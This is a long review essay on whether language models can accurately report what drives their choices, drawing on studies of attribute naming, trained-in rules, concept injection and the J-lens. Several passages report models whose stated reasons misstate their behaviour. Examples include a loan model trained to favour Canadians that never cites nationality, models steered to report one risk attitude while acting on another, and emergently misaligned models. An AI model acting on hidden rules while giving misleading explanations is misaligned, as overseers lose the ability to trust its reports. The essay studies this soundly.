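Users are more likely to ask why a model made a particular choice than to ask for its general weights. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested explanations of individual choices, using the models' native preferences. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to answer in a single line with its choice and then the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

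The study tested four fairly small models, each with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model reasons before it answers. For each model, setting and topic, the researchers fitted weights to the answers to 400 problems. They then used 100 new problems to check whether the weights predicted the model's choices and whether the attribute the model named was the main driver according to the weights. They presented each problem in four arrangements to balance out the effects of layout, and ran each arrangement three times.

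Overall, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. Treating all attributes as equally important predicted 69.2%, and counting how many attributes favoured each option predicted 63.4%. The models therefore had fairly consistent priorities, and the regression captured information about them that wasn't obvious from the options alone. But the attribute a model named was the main driver in only 61.0% of cases.

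The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the named attribute matched the recovered driver, first without thinking and then with thinking.

| Model | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5 → 72.2 | 80.4 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 77.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1 → 60.3 | 55.4 → 75.0 | 36.8 → 55.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2 → 63.3 | 70.3 → 78.9 | 59.4 → 64.7 |
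| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8 → 42.0 | 66.3 → 45.8 | 49.7 → 42.9 |

Thinking improved the match for the first three models on every topic and reduced it for Ministral on every topic. For Ministral, turning thinking on meant switching to a separately trained version, so the drop may have come from other differences between the two versions. The weights also predicted fewer of the thinking version's choices, about 65% compared with about 77% for the other version. It is harder to identify what drove erratic choices, so some of the drop may come from worse estimates of the weights rather than worse explanations by the model.

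Freedman and Toni also showed the model the same two options in a fresh conversation and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring attribute matched the recovered driver in 61.3% of cases, almost the same rate as when the model named one attribute directly.

To test whether the models were naming attributes at random, the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with something irrelevant to patients, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in 0.3% and 0.2% of cases, which rules out random naming. According to the fitted weights, the attributes were the main driver in 1.6% and 1.1% of cases, so the regression also rarely produced this kind of error. The low naming rates don't show that the models knew what had driven their choices, because anyone making up a sensible reason for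 choosing a drug would also avoid mentioning the label's border.

### Is the recovered driver the real one?

These experiments estimate what drove each choice from the fitted weights, rather than observing it directly, and assume that the attributes' contributions add up. If the estimate is wrong, a faithful explanation will be counted as a mistake.

Freedman and Toni calculated the 61.0% figure in a way that makes the models look worse than they are. They defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the weights predicted. In about a fifth of cases, the model chose the other option, so the supposed driver favoured the option it rejected. A model would rarely give that attribute as its reason. If none ever did, all the matches came from the 80.4% of cases that the weights predicted correctly, and the match rate in those cases was 61.0 ÷ 80.4, or about 76%. Much of the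 gap between 80.4% and 61.0% would then come from counting the wrongly predicted cases as mismatches.

The problem doesn't arise in another test, where the researchers defined the driver by the option the model chose. Two models compared plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The weights predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. Naming the right attribute is also harder in this test because there are six to choose from instead of four.

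Near ties are another source of apparent mistakes. If two attributes contribute almost equally, a small error in the weights can reverse their order, and either would be a reasonable answer. Freedman and Toni therefore measured the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions in favour of the chosen option. In the invented drug choice, the gap is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The attribute the model named differed from the recovered driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

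Many of the mismatches are therefore cases where the top attributes were close, but in some, one attribute was well ahead. The 89% agreement in the clearest cases isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, because one attribute tends to be well ahead when it is the only one that favours the chosen option, and anyone who compared the two options could then name it.

The results don't seem to depend much on the assumption that contributions add up in a simple way. The researchers tried one version of the regression in which a two-step difference could count for more or less than twice a one-step difference, and another that used the model's choices for each exact combination of differences. On the three main topics, these versions gave the same driver as the original in 95.8% and 92.9% of cases, and the driver still matched the attribute the model named in 60% to 61% of cases.

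The best evidence that the weights identify what drove a choice comes from removing attributes and seeing whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this for GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, all without thinking before the answer. They either deleted an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options. In 314 cases, the model had named one attribute and the weights pointed to another.

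| Change to the prompt | Choice changed when applied to recovered driver | Choice changed when applied to named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Across the study, two answers to the same problem from different runs or arrangements differed about 27% of the time, so some of these choices would have changed anyway. The named attributes may therefore have had less effect than the last column suggests. But random variation should affect both columns about equally, so it doesn't explain why the recovered driver made so much more difference. When the model's report differed from the weights, the weights were usually the better guide to what would change the choice.

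### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Self-Interpretability* is often optimistic about models' self-reports, while Freedman and Toni conclude that models have only limited verbal access to what drives their decisions. The first study trained preferences into models and the second used native ones, but this probably isn't the main reason their conclusions differ. Before any training on reports, the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights was 0.46 for native preferences, not far below the 0.54 for trained-in ones.

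The two measures test different knowledge. Suppose the model in the invented drug choice reports weights of 75 for efficacy, 100 for safety, 42 for adherence and 25 for durability. These weights are in almost exactly the same proportions as the fitted weights, so the correlation is close to 1. The same model can still name safety as the main driver when it was efficacy. To name the right one, it would have to multiply each weight by the difference between the drugs on that attribute and compare the results.

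In *Self-Interpretability*, a report can also achieve much of the possible correlation by getting the direction of a preference right, such as whether Macbeth prefers a large condo or a small one. In Freedman and Toni's problems, a higher rating was always better, so a model could only succeed by knowing which advantage counted for more. *Self-Interpretability* also averaged ten reports for each customer, which cancels out some random error, while Freedman and Toni scored every answer separately.

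However, Freedman and Toni's problems made it easier to guess the right attribute. At most three of the four attributes could favour the chosen option, so a model that picked one of those at random would be right at least a third of the time whenever the attribute that drove the choice was among them. A model could do better by relying on the general view that efficacy and safety matter in a drug. *Self-Interpretability* ruled out that kind of guess for its trained-in preferences, so its correlation of 0.54, though it looks lower, is better evidence that a model knows something about its own choices than a match rate of 61%.

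The decisiveness scores may help explain why models name the wrong attribute. An attribute on which two options are equal can't favour either, so it should score zero. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B scored such attributes above zero in more than 87% of cases. The average score for these attributes was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for attributes on which the options differed. The models seem to have confused an attribute's general importance with how much it mattered to the particular choice, as the model in the invented case did when it said "safety".

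With thinking, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B mistakenly gave tied attributes a score above zero in less than half a percent of cases, while the thinking version of Ministral did so in more than 87%. The first three are also the models that named the driver more often with thinking. The scores came from separate conversations, so this doesn't prove that the same mistake caused the wrong answers about the driver, but it suggests that some models can roughly report their general preferences and fail to apply them to the options they are given.

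## Can a model describe a rule that training taught it?

Macbeth's condo preferences are one example of what researchers can train into a model and then ask it about. In general, researchers choose a behaviour, such as always taking the riskier of two bets, and train a model to behave that way without ever stating the rule. They either fine-tune the model on examples or let it answer and reward the answers that fit. After checking that the model follows the rule in new cases, they start a new conversation without the examples and ask the model what it tends to do.

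Training a rule into a model and then asking the model to describe it is the most direct test of whether knowledge can shape a model's behaviour without being available to its reasoning. The researchers know which rule they trained in, whereas they have to estimate ordinary preferences from the model's choices. The model can't reread the training examples, so a correct answer has to come from a guess or from the changes training made inside the model. In that respect, a trained-in tendency resembles a value stored under model-free control.

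A correct answer is only weak evidence that the model can describe the rule it learned, though, if the untrained model would have guessed the same answer. A wrong answer is also inconclusive if training damaged the model's ability to discuss the subject, or if the model learned the right behaviour by some method other than the rule.

### Models that described their own tendencies

Betley and colleagues introduced several versions of this test in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one, they fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions in which neither option was labeled as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes one of their questions, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the answer, "Risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on examples of insecure code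 could say that the code it wrote was insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the tests on open models. The third was a game in which the model tried to get a user to say a particular word without saying the word first. The researchers trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added numbers, and left the original model unchanged. The table shows how often the models' answers described the trained behaviour.

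| Trained behaviour | Model | Adapter in one layer | Adapter in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

Some questions were easy to guess. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which a model answering at random would get right half the time. In another, the researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. The closest thing to a baseline is a test in which they pushed Qwen2.5-Coder's activations towards risk-taking and asked it about its code. The model gave the "insecure" answers only 18% to 22% of the time, so guessing doesn't explain the 85%.

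*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested a broader trait. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can make a model harmful in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The models became more harmful on unrelated prompts and rated themselves as more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, their self-ratings rose from near zero to an average of 0.62 after the trivia training and 0.36 after the code training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The models can't have been repeating their training data, since the wrong trivia answers contained no statements about being harmful.

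### Rules that models followed without stating

In *Do models say what they learn?*, an online write-up of preliminary work, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend whether to approve loans. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving each recommendation. Training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, whatever their finances. The model learned this rule within about 150 steps and followed it in 99.5% of its recommendations on 2,000 new applications.

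The model never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it restated the applicant's details. One applicant was a 65-year-old Canadian who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended approval. When the researchers changed only his nationality, it cited financial strain and recommended rejection.

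They also trained the model to follow rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. After training on the gender rule, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to 98%, but the model still seldom gave it as a reason. The only rule that often appeared in the stated reasons was one favouring applicants with money left over, and the model had already talked about income before training.

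Nationality seems to have influenced the recommendations largely through the written reasoning, much as the professor's opinion did in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment. When the researchers changed the nationality in the prompt but kept the old reasoning, about 85% of recommendations stayed the same. A reader objected that the model might have decided before writing anything and then used the text as a reminder. In response, the researchers deleted the second half of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. Only about 37% of recommendations then stayed the same, so the nationality in the prompt could still redirect half-finished reasoning.

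This study shows that the model didn't volunteer the rule, but it doesn't show whether the model could have stated it, because the researchers read its reasoning for each decision and did not ask about the rule in a fresh conversation. They caution that they used a single model, that its earlier training may discourage it from citing nationality or gender, and that it is often unclear whether reasoning relies on an attribute. They also note that reward can only strengthen what a model already writes, and this one never gave nationality as a reason to begin with.

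*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to do several tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them directly for the rules in a separate conversation. One task was to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. Another was Hot Square Capture, a game invented for the study. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four grid and can capture the other's piece only when moving from a "hot" square. Hot squares alternate with ordinary ones, like the two colors on a chessboard.

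Both models could state the sorting rule, but not reliably, and they sometimes described it as alphabetical order. The correct answers may have been guesses, since ascending order is the obvious way to sort numbers. The researchers had seen correct guesses in a different task, where the model had to look up two numbers in a table and add them. The model often stated that rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the rule about as often before any training.

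Both models also learned to play Hot Square Capture, but neither could explain it. They invented rules, such as one that allowed a move if the square *between* two pieces was hot. The researchers then trained the models by reward and let them reason in writing before each move, expecting this to produce sensible explanations. Both models learned the game again but still couldn't give its rules. GPT-OSS-20B kept writing that it didn't know them.

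The models may never have learned general rules for the game. The game has only 480 positions, so a model could instead learn a good move for each one. A model that then said it didn't know the rules would be right. The researchers found signs of such narrow learning in other tasks. For example, models that could sort a list were notably worse at inserting a new number in the right place. The researchers suggest that training on more varied versions of a task might make the task easier for models to describe.

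In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) used a rule that is easier to check, training Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from edited recipes, and another received a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. The untrained model avoided all five ingredients in 4% of dishes, and the trained versions did so in about 90%. Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would use.

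| | Untrained | Trained on examples | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers naming a banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The last row suggests why the models failed. Training had made them less likely to write "garlic" at all, even when describing what someone else would cook. Such a model can't list garlic among the things it avoids, even if it has learned that it has this habit. A better test would let the model answer without using the banned words, for example by choosing between numbered lists.

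Agarwal argues that the models still had access to the rule, because a model's list of the ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. But this figure apparently comes from a different model, because the model in that test left out garlic in only 19% of dishes. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes must leave out garlic in at least 90%.

### Preferences that became reportable late in training

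The rules in these studies were either easy to name or hard to report at all. Atkinson and colleagues trained random preferences into Qwen3-32B. The model first learned to choose by these preferences, and became able to report them only between 1,000 and 3,000 steps of training. The researchers compared the model at 1,000 steps with the model at 3,000 steps to find out what had changed inside it.

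The researchers first removed the trained adapter one layer at a time and noted when the choices and reports began to fail. In the 64-layer network, the later version depended on layers about five or six places nearer the start. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the later layers that handle wording to use it.

An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. When training updated all 40 layers, the model learned to make the intended choices but not to report what drove them. Its reports were much more accurate when training updated only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Freezing the early layers and training the later ones left the reports no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

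The team also tested whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the adapter. They taught new customers' preferences to the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, and kept 32 matched pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

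To check these estimates, the researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and gave the model the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that their reports and choices use some of the same stored information.

The similarity score can't yet reliably show whether a single model's reports are accurate, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some accurate reporters scored low, and the researchers say these may have been "correct confabulators", models that gave true reports by an unrelated route. When the team compared customers within one model, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated, at about 0.20.

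The researchers also ran the model with written reasoning switched on, and its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. So the model may have been able to work out its preferences by reasoning before it could report them directly, perhaps by trying out choices in writing first. This was a single run, and the researchers don't explain how the reasoning helped.

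### What separates the successes from the failures

| What training taught | Model size | Method | Common name for it? | Could the model describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 9 billion | Examples | Yes | Yes |
| Writing insecure code | 32 billion | Examples | Yes | Usually |
| General harmfulness | Three sizes, not public | Examples | Yes | Roughly |
| Random preferences | 32 billion | Examples | No | Only after long training |
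| Sorting numbers | 8 and 20 billion | Examples | Yes | Sometimes, perhaps by guessing |
| Hot Square Capture | 8 and 20 billion | Both | No | No |
| Five banned ingredients | 8 billion | Both | No | Hardly ever |
| Approving Canadians | 7 billion | Reward | Yes | Not asked directly |

The clearest successes involve broad traits with common names, so they can't show whether the breadth or the name matters more. "Risk-seeking" and "insecure" were common words in the models' earlier training data, and each covers behaviour in many situations. No ordinary word covers a ban on garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. A commenter on the Hot Square Capture study suggested another reason, that a model trained to take risks can conclude that it is the type of character who takes risks, but no familiar type of character knows the rules of an invented game.

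Model size matters less in this comparison than the kind of rule. A model with 9 billion parameters described itself as risk-seeking, while one with 20 billion couldn't explain a small board game. Size did matter for the random preferences, since the smaller Qwen models learned to follow them but not to report them.

All the clear successes came from training on examples, but that may be a coincidence, because the experiments with rewards all taught narrow rules. Two experiments taught the same rule by both methods, and the models failed to describe it either way. In the recipe study, models trained with a reward gave worse reports than models trained on examples, but the reward penalised the words they needed to describe the rule.

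### Did training teach the description as well?

As with Macbeth's condos, training on risky choices may have changed a model's behaviour and its self-description separately. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025), who also worked on *Self-Interpretability*, call this *causal bypassing* because the training changes the report without going through the state the report describes. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had left open whether their own results were "two different effects of the same training data".

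Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple way a model could become able to describe a rule that training taught it. They trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky or safe choices, using an adapter in one layer. The adapter changed the activations along nearly the same direction whatever the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a single trained direction, which they added just before the model answered. The model described its attitude to risk at least as well as it had with the adapter.

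In a model trained to avoid risk, the words that the adapter's direction favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for "reduce" in several languages. Adding such a direction could make a model both choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious, without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead interprets the same result as a sign that the self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The direction would change the answer under either account, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

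Asking the model about other people could help separate the two accounts. If a model trained to make cautious choices also starts to call its user cautious, the training has probably made the idea of caution more prominent in general. In the recipe study, training similarly changed what the model wrote about chefs as well as about itself.

If the simple account is right, models should also struggle to describe conditional behaviour, because a model that takes risks only after a certain trigger has no single tendency to name. Wang and colleagues' models learned such a behaviour almost perfectly but did worse than the original model when asked whether they had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had got better results on this test.

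Random preferences are harder to explain this way. Adding the same direction to every prompt would not give the model a separate preference for each character, such as low ceilings for Macbeth and a large refrigerator for Thor. And if every example had shifted choices and reports together, the reports would not have lagged so far behind the choices. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found suggests that the reports eventually came to depend on some of the same stored preferences as the choices. Those preferences are still a shared cause, but they are inside the model when it answers, so changing them should change the reports too.

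Other evidence suggests that a model's risk-taking and its reports about it can depend on different things. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added directions to the activations of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling games and self-reports with two questionnaires. The table gives the median effect of each kind of direction, scaled by how much the effects of random directions vary. The researchers treated values below 3.5 as no clear effect.

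| Where the direction came from | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers also combined directions that changed behaviour with directions that changed self-reports, to make a model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations designed to do it, depending on the model.

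These results contradict Wang and colleagues less than they seem to. The directions that Kocielnik and colleagues took from a model's choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. Those directions may have encoded something as narrow as how many cards to turn over, which a questionnaire about attitudes to risk would not detect. Wang and colleagues trained on many different scenarios, which could favour a more general idea of risk. Kocielnik and colleagues also changed activations directly rather than training the models, so their results show that behaviour and self-report can diverge, but not that they do in ordinary training.

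When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their harmful trivia models on correct answers, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, so most of the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models, whose self-ratings had also fallen. However, the harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. If retraining improved the models' usual behaviour more than their worst behaviour, a low self-rating could still fairly describe how they usually behaved.

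## What inside a model decides whether its knowledge can be reported?

A model that follows a rule it learned in training must store something that produces the behaviour, even if the model can't describe the rule. A hint can also change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Researchers investigate why only some of this information reaches a model's reports by changing its activations directly and checking whether the reports change.

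### Noticing an injected concept

Concept injection is the simplest experiment of this kind. For the earlier example of capital letters, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* obtained the pattern by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters. The paper then injected this pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at best, and generally did best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

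The researchers asked whether the model detected anything because its answer to a question about what it was thinking could have come from the push alone. A model pushed towards the word "love" could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" without detecting anything. A push towards "love" doesn't make "yes" more likely, so a model that answers "yes" has probably registered something about its own state. The researchers call this evidence indirect because they did not find the internal representation responsible. They also warn that the details a model adds after a correct detection, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be made up.

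Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models at various layers and strengths. They scored whether a model detected the injection separately from whether it named the concept. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across layers, excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept |
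|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Qwen's detection rate was highest at layer 30 and its naming rate at layer 70. In 80 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one.

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models' wrong guesses had no clear connection to the injected concepts and tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to a concept such as avalanches should sometimes come close, with a guess such as "snow".

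Noticing a change takes less information than identifying it. Suppose two numbers describe a model's state, and their normal values are 2 and 1. Injecting "bread" adds 3 to the first number, and injecting "volcano" adds 3 to the second. A mechanism that measures only the distance from normal gives 3 in both cases. The model could use that distance to report that something had changed, but it would have to guess whether the change was "bread" or "volcano", or get that information from somewhere else.

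Lederman and Mahowald suggest that correct names come from the ordinary effect of the injection, since a model pushed towards bread tends to write about bread. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones, about 43 words into the answer compared with 12 for injections at layer 35, as though the injection needed time to overcome the default.

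For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must have survived from the prompt in those cases, although Qwen may not have recognised it as an injected thought.

Injection also made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to other questions with a similar setup, though the researchers found little sign of this with plain questions whose answer was clearly no. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their case on the layers where Qwen answered "yes" clearly more often about itself than about another model, including layer 30.

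The models also made the opposite error. When they answered "no" after an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in trials without an injection. The last layers then reversed this. The models' answers may therefore understate how often they registered the injection.

### A lens for words a model could write

To read those middle layers, Lederman and Mahowald used the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through a model into word probabilities as though they came from the final layer. It is less reliable in earlier layers, which represent information differently from the final layer.

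Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference. Their *Jacobian lens* starts from how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a Jacobian. The team calculated it on 1,000 texts and took the average:

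J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the final layer. To read a particular set of activations, the lens multiplies them by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual last step:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are those the activations would tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

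Averaging shrinks effects that occur in only one context. Suppose a pattern raises the score of "France" by 2 in each of ten texts. In only one of them, a question about capitals, it also raises the score of "Paris" by 6. The average effects are 2 for "France" and 0.6 for "Paris", so the lens links the pattern mainly to "France".

The lens gives every token its own direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. Without the limit on the number of vectors, the J-space could include almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers.

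For any set of activations, the researchers can find the nearest point in the J-space and treat the remainder as lying outside it. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, it began to hold meaningful content a little over a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the next token.

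### Which part of a concept reaches the report

In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When the team replaced the J-lens vector for soccer with an equal amount of the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

The team also tested whether a pattern for rugby outside the J-space would work just as well. They recorded the activations produced by prompts such as "Tell me about rugby", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength.

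| What the researchers swapped | New concept reached the model's top five candidate answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

A concept that reaches the top five is a likely answer, but the model may give a different one. The last row reports a test of whether the rest of the concept had worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. Blocking that route eliminated the effect.

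The results were much the same with injected thoughts. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without an injection, its most likely guess was "elephant", a word already prominent in the lens while the model read the prompt. When the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the user's message, the model named that concept in most trials. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well, while injecting the rest produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

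The team also found that a small share of *attention heads*, the components of attention layers, carry the concept from the user's message to the reply. Switching off the 1% of heads that best carried J-lens vectors forward through the text cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

These results may help explain why Qwen and Llama detected more injections than they could name. Lederman and Mahowald injected whole concept patterns, and in Sonnet 4.5 such patterns lie mostly outside the J-space. But neither study tested this explanation, and Qwen and Llama may differ from Sonnet 4.5.

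The team found J-lens vectors by measuring their effects on the model's words, so it is expected that these vectors affect what the model reports. Stronger evidence comes from reasoning steps that the model never writes. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers ran similar swaps on 90 such problems, using patterns found without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of the unwritten step produced the answer that matched the swap in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the step did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

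Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), considered the simpler explanation that the pattern for France might contain some of the pattern for Paris, so swapping one country for another would swap their capitals directly. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should take effect at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the unwritten step, such as the country, took effect earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation, found this evidence against the simpler explanation convincing. But on some prompts in his own tests of a Qwen model, the two swaps were about equally effective.

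In another experiment, the team showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last result had made it happy or sad. Before the model chose, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts reversed the choice in both versions. The plan to repeat or switch therefore drove the choice, and it was in a form the model could presumably report. The researchers did not ask the model to explain its choice, so it is unknown whether its explanation would have been correct.

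### Using a fact without having a word for it

A model can use information that never enters its J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next and asked it for the next word. It answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When they instead asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage, and the model answered correctly. They found the same pattern with verb tense.

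The model evidently used the grammar in both cases, but represented its label only when the question called for it. If someone asked afterwards why it had chosen "unacceptable", the model might work out a correct answer about grammar at that point, without drawing on the process that chose the word.

Line length is a clearer example because the researchers also tested what drove the behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage that has regular line breaks and break the new lines at about the right width. When it read a passage in order to continue it, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

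In other cases, a concept is in the J-space but the task doesn't use it. The team gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language for another in the J-space. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Before the exchange | After exchanging Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
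| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an added French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but only the first two kinds of task depended on it. A concept's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't show that it drove the model's behaviour. A model might correctly report that it wrote in Spanish because the passage was in Spanish, even though only the report depended on the J-space. After the exchange, it would presumably still write in Spanish but report French.

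Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. But its accuracy on problems with an unwritten step fell to near zero when they removed the vectors across the widest range of layers. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the steps were then in the text.

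The researchers call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic". This resembles the idea of a habit, but the experiments didn't test whether such tasks rely on values learned from reward. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the pattern with choice blindness. They suggest that Claude's schoolbook account of how it adds may come from a similar gap between acting and reporting, but say there is still little evidence for this. A direct test would be to look for the rough estimate and the last-digit calculation in the J-space.

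### Concepts that stay out of the answer

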